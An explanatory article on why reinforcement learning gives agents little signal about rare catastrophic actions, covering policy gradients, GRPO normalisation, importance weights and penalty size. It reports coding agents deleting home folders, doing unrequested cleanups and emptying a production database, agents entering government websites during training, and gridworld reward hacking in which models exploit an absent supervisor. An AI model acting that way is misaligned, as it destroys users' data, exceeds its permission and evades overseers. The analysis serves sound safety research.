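# Rare catastrophic actions and sparse safety signal in agent reinforcement learning

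## What is a catastrophic agent action, and how are agents trained?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to run commands, edit files, send requests to websites and spend money, often over hundreds of steps without anyone checking each one. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts practice tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm makes the behaviour in the high-scoring attempts more likely. The worst things an agent can do, such as deleting a company's live database, rarely happen during practice, so training offers few examples from which it can learn to avoid them. Yet an agent that millions of people use will eventually do those things. Researchers have tried to address this with larger penalties, training that concentrates on the worst outcomes, and ways of showing the agent more danger than it would otherwise encounter.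 All of these have drawbacks, usually noisier learning or a distorted picture of how often danger occurs.

### The deletions of July 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026. Its flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, works as a coding agent in Codex, the company's programming tool. A day later, the technology investor Matt Shumer reported that it had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. According to *Incident 1671* (2026) in the AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures, Shumer was running Codex in a high-autonomy mode during a cleanup task. A subordinate reviewing agent reportedly misread the shorthand for his home folder and ran a command that erases a folder and everything inside it. Shumer stopped the process, but it had already deleted much of his home folder.

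Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, reported accounts from two other developers that were similar to Shumer's. Joey Kudish said that the agent finished his task correctly but then started a cleanup he hadn't asked for, in which a subordinate agent received a wrong or incomplete path and began deleting his home folder. Bruno Lemos said that the agent emptied the tables of a production database, the live one that serves real users. Lemos had wanted only a small set of test data for trying out an application on his own machine, according to 鹭羽 (2026) in *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac*, an article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI. The agent did that well enough and ran its tests, then cleared data without instruction.

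The evidence for these three accounts is uneven. OpenAI has confirmed the file deletions. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) on 16 July, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, wrote that the company had investigated "a handful of reports". Sottiaux found that, most commonly, the user had given Codex full access to the computer, with no sandbox (an isolated area that keeps commands from affecting anything outside it) and no automatic review of risky commands. The agent then tried to redefine HOME, the system's shorthand for the user's personal folder, to point to a temporary directory, and deleted the real folder by mistake. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* links this explanation to Shumer's loss, which is consistent with it.

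Sottiaux's statement deals with files and the home folder, so it does not obviously explain the database loss. The public evidence for that loss is Lemos's post and a screenshot in which the model wrote that it had "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests". A model's description of its own past actions is weaker evidence than a log of the commands. The only public evidence for the extent of the damage on the Macs is the owners' accounts. OpenAI says such deletions happen extremely rarely, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, but Sottiaux did not give the total number of sessions, so nobody outside the company can calculate a rate from the handful of reports.

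OpenAI had already described this kind of destructive overreach in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Its August fix mostly changed the software around the model. Codex now checks the target of a deletion command before running it, according to *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), a briefing by the consultancy Renascence that relays reporting from The Decoder. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* adds that OpenAI also gave the model further reinforcement learning against destructive behaviour, but this is an unsigned digest and therefore weak evidence. A mix-up over a variable also led an Anthropic model to delete a developer's files, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*.

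Agents can also do damage before anyone releases them. In June 2026, OpenAI's models entered Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation, as the company acknowledged in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). One site was a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* that OpenAI did not know of the breach for months. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation "obviously unacceptable", although the company's review found no evidence that patient records had been accessed, according to Compton (2026) in *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website*.

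### Severity, reversibility and intent

A catastrophic action is one whose harm is both severe and hard to reverse, whatever the agent intended. Introducing a program error that the next edit can undo is not catastrophic, and neither is permanently losing an unsaved shopping list, because the harm is minor.

Under this definition, whether a command is catastrophic depends on the situation. Programmers and agents routinely use the same delete command to clear out temporary folders, and it becomes catastrophic only when the path after it points to something valuable. The harm also depends on whether there is a backup. Kudish recovered his files from one, and Lemos had manually copied his database an hour before the agent emptied it. Without those copies, the same commands would have done far more harm. No backup can undo some actions, such as paying a stranger, posting a password on a public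 web page, or emailing every customer.

In training, it is better to score an agent's actions by what they risked than by what was actually lost. An agent that wipes a live database without checking for a backup takes the same risk whether or not a backup exists. If the score depended on whether there was one, the agent would learn that wiping a database without checking is sometimes acceptable.

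Accidents of this kind differ from misuse. When someone asks an agent to break into a bank's network, the harm is visible in the request, so developers can write thousands of such requests and train the model to refuse them. Lemos's request for test data was innocent, and no collection of forbidden requests would have included it. The damage came many steps later, because the agent ran a mistaken command and continued past the end of the task. The concern here is overeager agents that do terrible damage during ordinary work, which is hard to prevent because developers do not know in advance which tasks will lead to it.

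### How reinforcement learning changes an agent

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. This teaches it about programming and many other subjects but gives it little practice at completing long tasks. It then practices those tasks through reinforcement learning.

A typical task might be to repair a program whose tests fail. The developer puts a copy of the program on an isolated machine and gives the agent tools, such as a command line, a file editor and perhaps a web browser. At each step the agent receives a record of the request, its earlier actions and what the machine returned. This record is called the state, though strictly it is only the agent's view of the state, since the machine holds much that the agent has not looked at. The agent then chooses an action, such as a command to run, using its policy, which assigns a probability to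 every possible action in every state. Because the agent draws its actions at random from those probabilities, two attempts at the same task can go quite differently. One complete attempt is called a rollout, or trajectory. At the end, a grader gives the rollout a reward, often 1 if the repaired program passes its tests and 0 if it does not.

The grader rewards only what it checks. Kudish's agent completed the task correctly before it damaged his home folder. If this had happened in training and the grader had checked only the finished task, the rollout would have earned full marks.

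The aim of training is to adjust the policy so that the average reward rises. Write $\theta$ for the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ for the probability that the policy with those weights chooses action $a$ in state $s$. Write $\tau$ for a rollout, $p_\theta(\tau)$ for its probability and $R(\tau)$ for its reward. The average reward is

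$$J(\theta)=\sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau).$$

Nobody can compute this sum, because the number of possible rollouts is astronomical. The policy gradient is a way round the difficulty. It gives the direction in which to change the weights so that $J$ rises fastest, in a form that a modest number of sampled rollouts can estimate:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\theta}\left[\,A(\tau)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right].$$

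Here $\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\theta}$ is the average over rollouts from the current policy, $T$ is the number of steps in the rollout, and $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the change in the weights that most increases the log-probability of the action the agent took. The advantage $A(\tau)$ is the reward minus a baseline $b$, which is usually an estimate of the policy's average reward on that task. The update makes a rollout's actions more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the size of the update scales with the magnitude of the advantage.

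The derivation uses the fact that the gradient of any probability $p$ equals $p$ times the gradient of $\log p$. Applying this to each term of the sum for $J$ turns the gradient into an average over rollouts, which can be estimated by sampling. The probability of a rollout is a product of the probabilities of the policy's choices and the machine's responses, so its logarithm is a sum. The machine's responses do not depend on $\theta$, so their terms drop out of the gradient, and the algorithm does not require a model of how the machine responds to commands. Subtracting a fixed baseline leaves the average unchanged, because the probabilities of all rollouts always add up to 1 and the baseline's contribution therefore averages to zero.

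In this simple form of the formula, every action in a rollout shares one advantage, so the update gives a ruinous command at step 180 the same weight as a harmless file listing at step 3. Training can distinguish the two only by comparing many rollouts. If an action appears in none of the sampled rollouts, the update doesn't directly raise or lower its probability. That probability may still change because all actions share the same model parameters, but no data about the action guides the change.

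### Scoring an attempt against its siblings

The baseline has to come from somewhere. Older methods train a second model to predict the reward. Many developers of language models now use a cheaper device, group-relative training, of which the best-known version is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced by the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2024. The agent attempts one task several times, say $G$ times, and each attempt's advantage is its distance from the group's mean, usually divided by the group's standard deviation:

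$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Suppose the agent tries a task eight times and succeeds six times. The rewards are six ones and two zeros, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each failure about −1.73. The eight advantages add up to zero, and there are fewer failures than successes, so each failure's advantage is larger in magnitude.

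If all eight attempts succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the agent learns nothing from the group, even if one attempt nearly caused a disaster. (Programmers add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) Some variants don't divide by the standard deviation, on the grounds that doing so exaggerates small differences in groups where nearly all attempts score alike.

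### Noise, and samples from elsewhere

The algorithm estimates the gradient from a limited number of rollouts, so a second batch from the same policy would give a somewhat different estimate. Gradient variance measures how much these estimates scatter around the true value. For independent rollouts, the variance is inversely proportional to their number, so halving the typical error takes four times as many rollouts. When variance is high, single updates often point the wrong way, and training becomes slow or unstable. The main reason to use a baseline is that a good one reduces the variance without changing the average estimate.

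The policy gradient above is on-policy, meaning that it learns from actions the current policy chose. Off-policy learning uses actions from other sources, such as an earlier version of the agent, another model, a human, or a procedure designed to produce harmful actions. Even ordinary training is often slightly off-policy, because developers make several updates from one batch, and after the first update the policy is no longer the one that generated the batch.

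Samples from elsewhere arrive in the wrong proportions. The standard correction is the importance weight, the ratio between the probability of an action under the policy of interest and its probability under the proposal $q$, the distribution that actually produced it:

$$w=\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{q(a\mid s)}.$$

Take a state in which the policy deletes the wrong folder once in a thousand times, and a proposal that does so every second time:

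- a deletion from the proposal has weight 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002;
- any other action from it has weight 0.999 / 0.5 = 1.998.

Half the samples now show the deletion, so the developer sees many of them, but each has a weight of only 0.002. Their weighted share is 0.5 × 0.002 = 0.001, which is the policy's own rate, so the average is still correct.

The correction gets harder over a long rollout, because the weight of a whole rollout is the product of the ratios at all its steps. If the policy is 10% more likely than the proposal to take each of a hundred actions, the product is about 13,800. If it is 10% less likely, the product is about 0.00003. A few rollouts with very large weights can then dominate the estimate, and its variance rises steeply. Algorithms such as GRPO limit this by clipping, which means that a sample stops contributing to the update once its ratio moves too far from 1 in the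 direction the update is pushing it. Clipping makes training more stable but introduces some error in the average.

### Why a rare failure is still a frequent one

Suppose that an agent does something catastrophic in one session out of a million, and that people start ten million sessions a day. The expected number of catastrophes is

$$10{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 10 \text{ a day},$$

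or about 3,650 a year. If the failures are independent of one another, a day without any would come along about once in 22,000 days, or sixty years. A developer who ran ten thousand practice sessions with the same agent beforehand would nevertheless have a 99% chance of seeing no catastrophe at all.

An average over all sessions also doesn't show who bears the risk. The July deletions mostly affected people who had turned the protections off, if Sottiaux's account is right. If one session in a hundred runs without them and all the failures occur in those sessions, an overall rate of one in a million means a rate of one in ten thousand for that group. A programmer who starts twenty such sessions every working day, or about five thousand a year, has roughly a 39% chance of a catastrophe within the year.

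## Why does ordinary training stop teaching an agent about rare harms?

For a catastrophe to happen, the agent has to be in a dangerous situation and then do the harmful thing there. It can erase someone's home folder only if the folder is within reach and something, such as an empty path variable, points a delete command at it. The probability of a catastrophe in one rollout is therefore a product:

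$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(\text{dangerous state}) \times P(\text{harmful action}\mid\text{dangerous state}).$$

Suppose one rollout in 10,000 reaches a cleanup step with an empty path variable, and the agent runs the delete command anyway in 1 of 100 such cases. The deletion then happens in about one rollout in a million (1/10,000 × 1/100). The first factor measures state rarity and the second measures action rarity. If there are many kinds of dangerous state, the total rate is approximately the sum of these products.

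Some remedies for rarity make the agent reach the dangerous step more often, while others make the harmful action more likely once it is there. A second agent might reach the dangerous step once in 100 rollouts but run the command there only once in 10,000 times, so its overall rate is also one in a million. If a developer starts every rollout at the dangerous step, the first agent will delete the folder in about one rollout in 100, which gives training plenty of examples, but the second will still do it only once in 10,000. To get more examples from the second agent, the developer has to make the harmful action itself more frequent, for instance by drawing actions from a proposal distribution that gives it a higher probability.

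In training, the first factor can even be zero. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system Amazon uses to run practice environments for its coding agents. Each rollout takes place in a sandbox that contains the files for one programming task, and Amazon's standard settings for these tasks block outgoing network traffic. This setup protects the outside world, but it also leaves the agent with no customer database to empty and no way to email anybody. An agent might therefore face those dangers every day in deployment without having encountered them in training.

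### Half an event in 500,000 rollouts

At a rate of one in a million, a training run of 500,000 rollouts has an expected 0.5 catastrophes. The probability of seeing none at all is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}\right)^{500{,}000}\approx e^{-0.5}\approx 0.61.$$

So in about three runs out of five, the agent gets no direct information about the catastrophe.

For a coding agent, 500,000 rollouts is a lot. Yan and colleagues report that Amazon created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs over two weeks in October 2026. That is about 26,000 per run, including the extra sandboxes that Amazon uses for grading. Even if every sandbox had held a rollout, a run would have had only a 2.6% chance of containing a one-in-a-million event. Training on single questions takes less compute and can include more rollouts. One of the models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) learned from 512 answers at each training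 step, so it would have reached 500,000 after about 980 steps.

Failures are also most common early in training and become rarer as the agent improves. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling. After 300,000 practice episodes, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Another 300,000 episodes at that rate would have produced about three falls.

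A catastrophe during training affects the agent's reward only if the grader checks for it. When one of Amazon's agents finishes a task, the trainer extracts its changes to the program, applies them to a clean copy in a second sandbox and runs the tests there. This stops leftovers in the first sandbox from affecting the result, but it also hides from the grader any damage the agent did to unrelated folders in the first sandbox.

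### When every attempt in a group is safe

Group-relative training makes the shortage worse, because it learns only from differences between attempts at the same task. Suppose that the developer does check for catastrophes and subtracts a penalty $C$ for each one. Write $U_i$ for the task score of attempt $i$, and let $H_i$ be 1 if the attempt included a catastrophic action and 0 otherwise. Before any division by the standard deviation, the advantage is

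$$A_i=(U_i-\bar U)-C\,(H_i-\bar H),$$

where the bars denote group averages. If all the attempts are safe, every $H_i$ is zero and so is their average, and the term containing $C$ disappears. The agent may still learn a good deal about programming from the group, but it learns nothing from the penalty, however large. Giving a bonus for safe behaviour doesn't help either, since every attempt earns the bonus and subtracting the average removes it again.

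With eight attempts per group and a rate of one in a million, about one group in 125,000 contains a catastrophe. In the other groups, if the task scores are also equal, the group's update is zero. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) prove this from the policy gradient formula in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*. Some developers add a separate penalty for drifting from the original model, and *ExTra* (2026) includes a proof that this penalty is then the only thing still changing the weights. It pulls the agent back towards its old behaviour, whether or not that behaviour was safe.

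Developers often discard such groups. In *AgenticRoboRL* (2026), which applies the methods of coding agents to robots, the agent attempts each task six times, and a group in which all six attempts score the same contributes no training samples. The method in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) scores programs by whether they pass tests and keeps only the groups with both passes and failures. This filtering concentrates training on tasks of the right difficulty, but because it is based on task success, it would discard a group of eight passing attempts even if one of them had wiped a folder, unless another check had marked that attempt as a failure.

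Ordinary training can also strengthen dangerous habits, because all the actions in a rollout share one advantage. If an agent deletes a temporary folder without checking the path and then passes the tests, it becomes more likely to delete folders without checking.

### The signal fades even with perfect sampling

Sample size is only part of the problem, so using more computing power to run more rollouts would not fully solve it. Even if a developer could calculate the exact average gradient, as if from infinitely many rollouts, learning would still slow down as the harmful action became rarer.

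A language model gives each possible action a score, known as a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function: it raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the total. (Real models do this one token, meaning a word or fragment of a word, at a time, but it is simpler to treat a whole command as one action.) Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the exact gradient for the case in which every action in every state has its own adjustable logit $z(s,a)$. Up to a constant, it is

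$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z(s,a)} \;\propto\; d(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,A(s,a),$$

where $d(s)$ is how often the policy visits the state and $A(s,a)$ is the advantage of that single action. State rarity and action rarity both appear in the formula, and each shrinks the gradient in proportion. For a state that the agent never visits, the gradient is exactly zero.

Now take an agent that is already in the dangerous state. It chooses the harmful action with a small probability $p$ and pays a penalty $C$ when it does, and every other action earns zero. The average reward is $J=-pC$. Suppose that training adjusts only the harmful action's logit $z$. Under softmax, $dp/dz=p(1-p)$, which is nearly $p$ when $p$ is small, so

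$$\frac{dJ}{dz}=-C\,p(1-p)\approx -pC.$$

Training moves $z$ along this gradient. Let $t$ be the amount of training, measured as the number of updates times the learning rate. Then $dz/dt\approx -pC$, and the probability changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=\frac{dp}{dz}\cdot\frac{dz}{dt}\approx p\cdot(-pC)=-Cp^2.$$

The probability enters twice. The gradient is small because the agent seldom takes the action, and a given change in the logit then moves a small probability by only a small amount. Since the derivative of $1/p$ is $-1/p^2$ times the derivative of $p$, the equation has a simple solution:

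$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\frac1p\right)=C,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{1}{p(t)}=\frac{1}{p_0}+Ct,$$

where $p_0$ is the starting probability. Halving $p$ means doubling $1/p$, which takes $1/(Cp_0)$ units of training. With $C=1$, the time needed is:

| Change in the probability of the harmful action | Units of training |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 | 999,000 |
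| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

Halving the probability from one in a million takes a thousand times as long as halving it from one in a thousand. If the agent is in the dangerous state only a fraction $d$ of the time, the gradient is multiplied by $d$ and halving takes $1/(Cdp_0)$ units. The agent from the start of this section, with $d$ of 1 in 10,000 and $p_0$ of 1 in 100, would need a million units, or 100 if it always started in the dangerous state.

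This slowness also occurs outside the simplified example. Mei and colleagues proved that, when each action in each state has its own logit, the gap between the policy's average reward and the best possible one eventually shrinks no faster than a constant divided by the number of updates, even with exact gradients. They also showed that learning is much faster with an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping the choice of actions varied. But the resulting policy always gives every action some probability. In the example with $C=1$, a bonus of strength 0.1 would leave the harmful action about 1/22,000 as likely as each harmless one, which is far too often for a widely used agent.

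Real language models share their weights across all situations, so these formulas don't describe them exactly. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves a related result that does cover them. For any given input, the expected gradient is small whenever the standard deviation of the reward is small, even if the average reward is far from the best possible. The paper focuses on models that nearly always give poor answers and so rarely find a good one, but the theorem applies equally to an agent that nearly always behaves well.

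Modern optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient before applying it, but Razin and colleagues point out that Adam does this for the whole batch, so an input with a tiny gradient still contributes almost nothing compared with the others. The problem remained in their experiments, which used Adam to train the small language models GPT-2 and T5-base. Raising the learning rate, making the model's choices more random and adding an entropy bonus were all inadequate. A short period of supervised training on good answers helped, because its gradient doesn't depend on the model finding those answers by itself.

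### Indirect ways for the probability to fall

An agent can become less likely to take a harmful action without ever taking it. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) name two ways this can happen.

Training can make a harmful action rarer by making other actions more likely. Probabilities add up to 1, so if the probability that an agent checks the path first rises from 50% to 90%, all its other actions must share 10% instead of 50%. If their relative proportions stay the same, the harmful action becomes five times rarer. But this requires the agent to visit the dangerous state in training, and checking must score better than the alternatives it tries there. If the agent finishes the task just as well without checking, training won't teach it to check. The effect also runs out once the agent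 checks 99.9% of the time, because there is little probability left to move.

Generalisation can also affect how an agent handles rare harms. An agent penalised for deleting the wrong file in a small project may become more careful with databases too, because the same weights govern both choices. This could matter a great deal, since minor accidents are much more common than catastrophes. But generalisation can also make the agent less careful, for example if many harmless cleanups teach it that deleting things quickly earns reward. And an agent that has learned to avoid a catastrophe stops encountering it, so later training on other tasks may gradually erase what it learned.

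Zhao and colleagues could calculate the probability of bad outputs exactly in only one small experiment. There, standard methods reduced the probability quickly at first and then made little further progress, as expected from the formula for $1/p$.

### When the safe action is the one the agent never tries

The same arithmetic can keep an agent from learning good behaviour. Mei and colleagues give an example with three actions worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. If the policy starts out choosing the best action 5% of the time and the second-best 1% of the time, it is close to optimal after 100 updates. If those percentages are swapped, it first settles on the second-best action and takes more than 7,000 updates to leave it. This happens because the second-best action starts out more common and so receives larger updates. Unlucky sampling plays no part, since the gradients are exact.

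Çağatan and Zhao (2026) found in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* that language models can get stuck in a similar way. They used text versions of puzzles from AI Safety Gridworlds, a 2017 set of small grid-based puzzles that test whether an agent behaves safely. Some of the puzzles have both an observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designer wanted. They trained four sizes of the open-weight model Qwen2.5 (1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters) on four of the puzzles, using GRPO with four attempts per group.

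In the Boat Race puzzle, the agent is supposed to drive laps around a track and earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The models learned to move back and forth over a single arrow instead. The models with 7 and 14 billion parameters reached an observed reward of about 22, but their hidden reward ended near 0, compared with about 50 for driving laps. In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut to the goal crosses a tile that costs points only when a supervisor is present. The models learned to take the shortcut, and even the largest had a hidden reward of only about 25 when its observed reward was about 40. Before training, all four models did badly on both rewards, without this gap between them.

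Çağatan and Zhao's explanation is that the models were competent enough to find a rewarding strategy at once, and GRPO reinforced it before they had tried the safe one. They tested several possible fixes:

- Larger models fell into the same behaviour on these two puzzles.
- Finer credit assignment, which compares individual actions taken from the same state, did not change the outcome. If no attempt contains the safe action, there is nothing to compare.
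- Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed the short cut in Absent Supervisor, but the model still settled on it.
- Showing the model its last ten steps instead of two made no difference.
- A small entropy bonus had no useful effect, and one ten times larger made the models produce incoherent text.

The gridworld agents nearly always did the wrong thing and never sampled the safe alternative. A deployed coding agent has the opposite problem, because it nearly always does the right thing and its practice runs never include the harmful action. In both cases, training cannot compare safe and harmful behaviour because the runs contain only one of them. A developer would notice the gridworld failures in the first few tests, unlike the coding agent's rare failures.

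The reward was part of the problem in both puzzles, so the experiment is weaker evidence than it first appears that the models failed only because they didn't explore. In Boat Race, a much larger model that drove proper laps without any training earned an observed reward of about 24, hardly more than the 22 from shuttling back and forth. The reward would barely have favoured laps even if the smaller models had tried them. In Absent Supervisor, the shortcut earns more reward whenever the supervisor is away.

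Island Navigation is a cleaner test because its reward and its safety measure are the same. The smaller models learned to walk into the water, which ended the episode early and so lost fewer points than wandering. But one of the three 14-billion-parameter runs found the real goal and scored close to the maximum. Training worked well in the fourth puzzle, Distributional Shift, which changes the layout between training and testing.

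The study was also small, with at most a few runs per setting, and the largest models' runs on Boat Race and Absent Supervisor stopped before fully converging. The prompts didn't tell the models what the task was, although real users normally do. In a separate test without training, Çağatan and Zhao told a 235-billion-parameter model that the aim of Boat Race was to complete laps, and its hidden reward rose from about −9 to 22.

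## Does a larger penalty make up for rarity?

The expected harm from an action is the probability of harm times its severity, so one remedy for rarity is to make the penalty as large as the real harm. Suppose that checking a path before every deletion reduces an agent's reward by 0.01, because slower attempts score slightly lower, and prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise occur in one rollout in a million. With a penalty of 1, skipping the check reduces the agent's reward by an average of 0.000001 per rollout, so it scores higher by skipping. With a penalty of 100,000, skipping reduces the average reward by 0.1, ten times as much as checking does.

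*The Oversight Game* (2025) is a mathematical study of when an agent should act alone and when it should ask a human. It proves that if every unsafe policy has at least a probability $\eta$ of committing a violation, a large enough finite penalty makes the best-scoring policy safe. The penalty required is proportional to $1/\eta$, so a harm a thousand times rarer needs a penalty a thousand times larger. Language models don't strictly meet the condition, since they give every action some probability, however small. The theorem also covers only which policy scores best, and training may not find that policy.

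With the exact gradient, a larger penalty should also speed up training. In the softmax example of the previous section, halving the probability of a harmful action took $1/(Cp_0)$ units of training, so a penalty of 1,000 would halve the probability a thousand times faster than a penalty of 1. But real training has to estimate the gradient from rollouts.

### The noise grows as fast as the signal

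In each rollout, the agent pays $C$ with probability $p$ and nothing otherwise. The penalty term therefore has mean $-pC$ and variance $p(1-p)C^2$. Averaging over $N$ independent rollouts divides the variance by $N$, so the typical error, as a fraction of the true value, is

$$\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)C^2/N}}{pC}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pN}}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}}.$$

A larger penalty $C$ does not reduce the relative error, because $C$ cancels. If a catastrophe occurs in one in a million rollouts, the typical error with 500,000 rollouts is about 140% of the true value. Reducing it to 10% takes 100 million rollouts.

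With a penalty of one million, the true average penalty is 1 per rollout. The 61% of training runs that contain no catastrophe have an average penalty of 0. The 30% that contain exactly one have an average of 2, and the 9% that contain more than one have an average of at least 4. No run has an average close to the true value. A smaller penalty reduces the true average and every run's average by the same factor.

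Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, prove under some regularity assumptions that the gradient has the same problem, with variance of order $1/(pN)$ relative to its squared size. Their alternative uses the mean and variance of total cost across rollouts, instead of only whether each rollout's cost crossed a limit. The noise then depends on how many rollouts incur any cost, so the method helps only if small costs are common.

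Graded penalties can also make the training of language models more stable. *ToolSciVer* (2026) describes a model that uses visual tools to check scientific claims. Graded penalties for malformed tool calls, failed executions and repeated errors led to smoother reward variance and gradient sizes than a sparse penalty did. A coding agent could similarly receive a small penalty for each careless deletion, although some catastrophes have no minor version that occurs often.

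### How group normalisation cancels the penalty

In group-relative training, the size of the penalty can disappear altogether. Suppose that $G$ attempts at a task earn the same task score and one of them is catastrophic. The harmful attempt's reward is $C(G-1)/G$ below the group mean, and the standard deviation is $C\sqrt{G-1}/G$. Its advantage is therefore

$$A_{\text{harm}}=-\frac{C(G-1)/G}{C\sqrt{G-1}/G}=-\sqrt{G-1}.$$

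If one of $G = 8$ attempts is catastrophic and the other seven earn equal rewards, the catastrophic attempt gets an advantage of −2.65, whether the penalty is 1, 100 or a million, and each safe attempt gets +0.38. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by $G-1$ instead of $G$, gives −2.47.) If seven attempts pass their tests and one fails harmlessly, the failure also gets −2.65, so the agent gets the same advantage for emptying a database as for failing a test.

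The penalty also distorts what the agent learns about the task. Take a group in which four of the eight attempts succeed, earning 1 point each, but one of the successful attempts empties a database and incurs a penalty of 100. The advantages depend on how the developer combines the two signals:

| Method | Harmful success | Safe success | Safe failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the penalty, subtract the mean, divide by the standard deviation | −2.65 | +0.395 | +0.365 |
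| Add the penalty and subtract the mean only | −87 | +13 | +12 |
| Standardise the task score and the penalty separately, then add | −1.65 | +1.38 | −0.62 |

Under the first method, the advantages of a safe success and a safe failure differ by only 0.03 in a group with a catastrophe, compared with 2 in a group with four successes and no catastrophe. The safe failures also get a positive advantage, so training makes them more likely. A one-in-a-million catastrophe affects only one group in 125,000, but more common violations could affect much of the training.

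Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, observed the cancellation in language-model agents, using a bonus instead of a penalty. The agents did text-based household tasks in ALFWorld and earned a small bonus for getting better at predicting what they would see next. When every attempt in a group failed, the bonus supplied most of the differences between them, and dividing by the standard deviation enlarged those differences to the usual scale of advantages. With bonus weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the amplified advantages reached about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, showing no trend. These values can exceed the limit for a small group because Wang's software pooled the individual steps of all the attempts. The agents' success rate ended at 1% or less at all three weights. Removing only the division brought success back to the level of agents trained without the bonus.

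### Dropping the division

Without the division, a larger penalty produces a larger advantage. But in an ordinary group where half the rollouts succeed, each advantage is ±0.5, so the −87 in the table is 174 times as large in magnitude. A single rollout can dominate the update, and the safe failures still get an advantage of +12.

Some variants of GRPO, such as Dr. GRPO, already drop the division for other reasons. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) describes Dr. GRPO as one of the most popular methods for training language models to reason.

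Experiments on language models have found that the division has mixed effects. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on school mathematics for 80 steps. A variant without the division, and with a different correction for length, scored 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs. Standard GRPO scored 52.6%, and the difference is within the spread between runs. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that dropping the division helped when rewards were dense and noisy but had little effect when they were sparse and noise-free. In *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains forecasting agents, the division made the agents' probabilities overconfident without significantly changing their accuracy.

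Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, trained a small model to call tools, with a reward between −3 and 3 for correct calls and up to 1 for the right output format. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards, the share of correctly formatted outputs was 0%, compared with 76% for standard GRPO, although accuracy barely changed. Plausibly, the format differences were too small to matter once the division no longer enlarged them. A small safety term could have too little effect for the same reason, though none of these experiments tested a penalty for a rare catastrophe.

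### Clipping

Developers often limit extreme values to keep training stable. Reward clipping replaces any reward beyond a limit with the limit itself. If the limit is −10, a penalty of 100,000 becomes 10, and the agent from the start of this section again scores higher by skipping the check. Curved reward transformations can instead exaggerate the worst outcomes.

Gradient clipping shrinks the whole gradient when its length exceeds a limit. Suppose the limit is 1, and a catastrophe contributes 100 to the gradient while the ordinary tasks in the batch contribute 1 in an unrelated direction. After clipping, the catastrophe contributes about 1 and the ordinary tasks about 0.01. Making the penalty ten times larger barely changes how strongly the update discourages the harmful action, but it cuts the ordinary tasks' contribution to about 0.001.

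GRPO's ratio clipping doesn't limit a huge penalty in the same way, because it takes effect only after an action's probability has changed. The first update from a batch is computed before that change, so clipping doesn't reduce the penalty's effect on it.

### Normalising safety separately

Developers can also standardise the task score and the penalty separately, then add the two advantages, with a weight $\lambda$ on the safety advantage. With $\lambda = 1$, as in the last row of the table, the gap between safe success and safe failure is back to 2, and safe failures again get a negative advantage.

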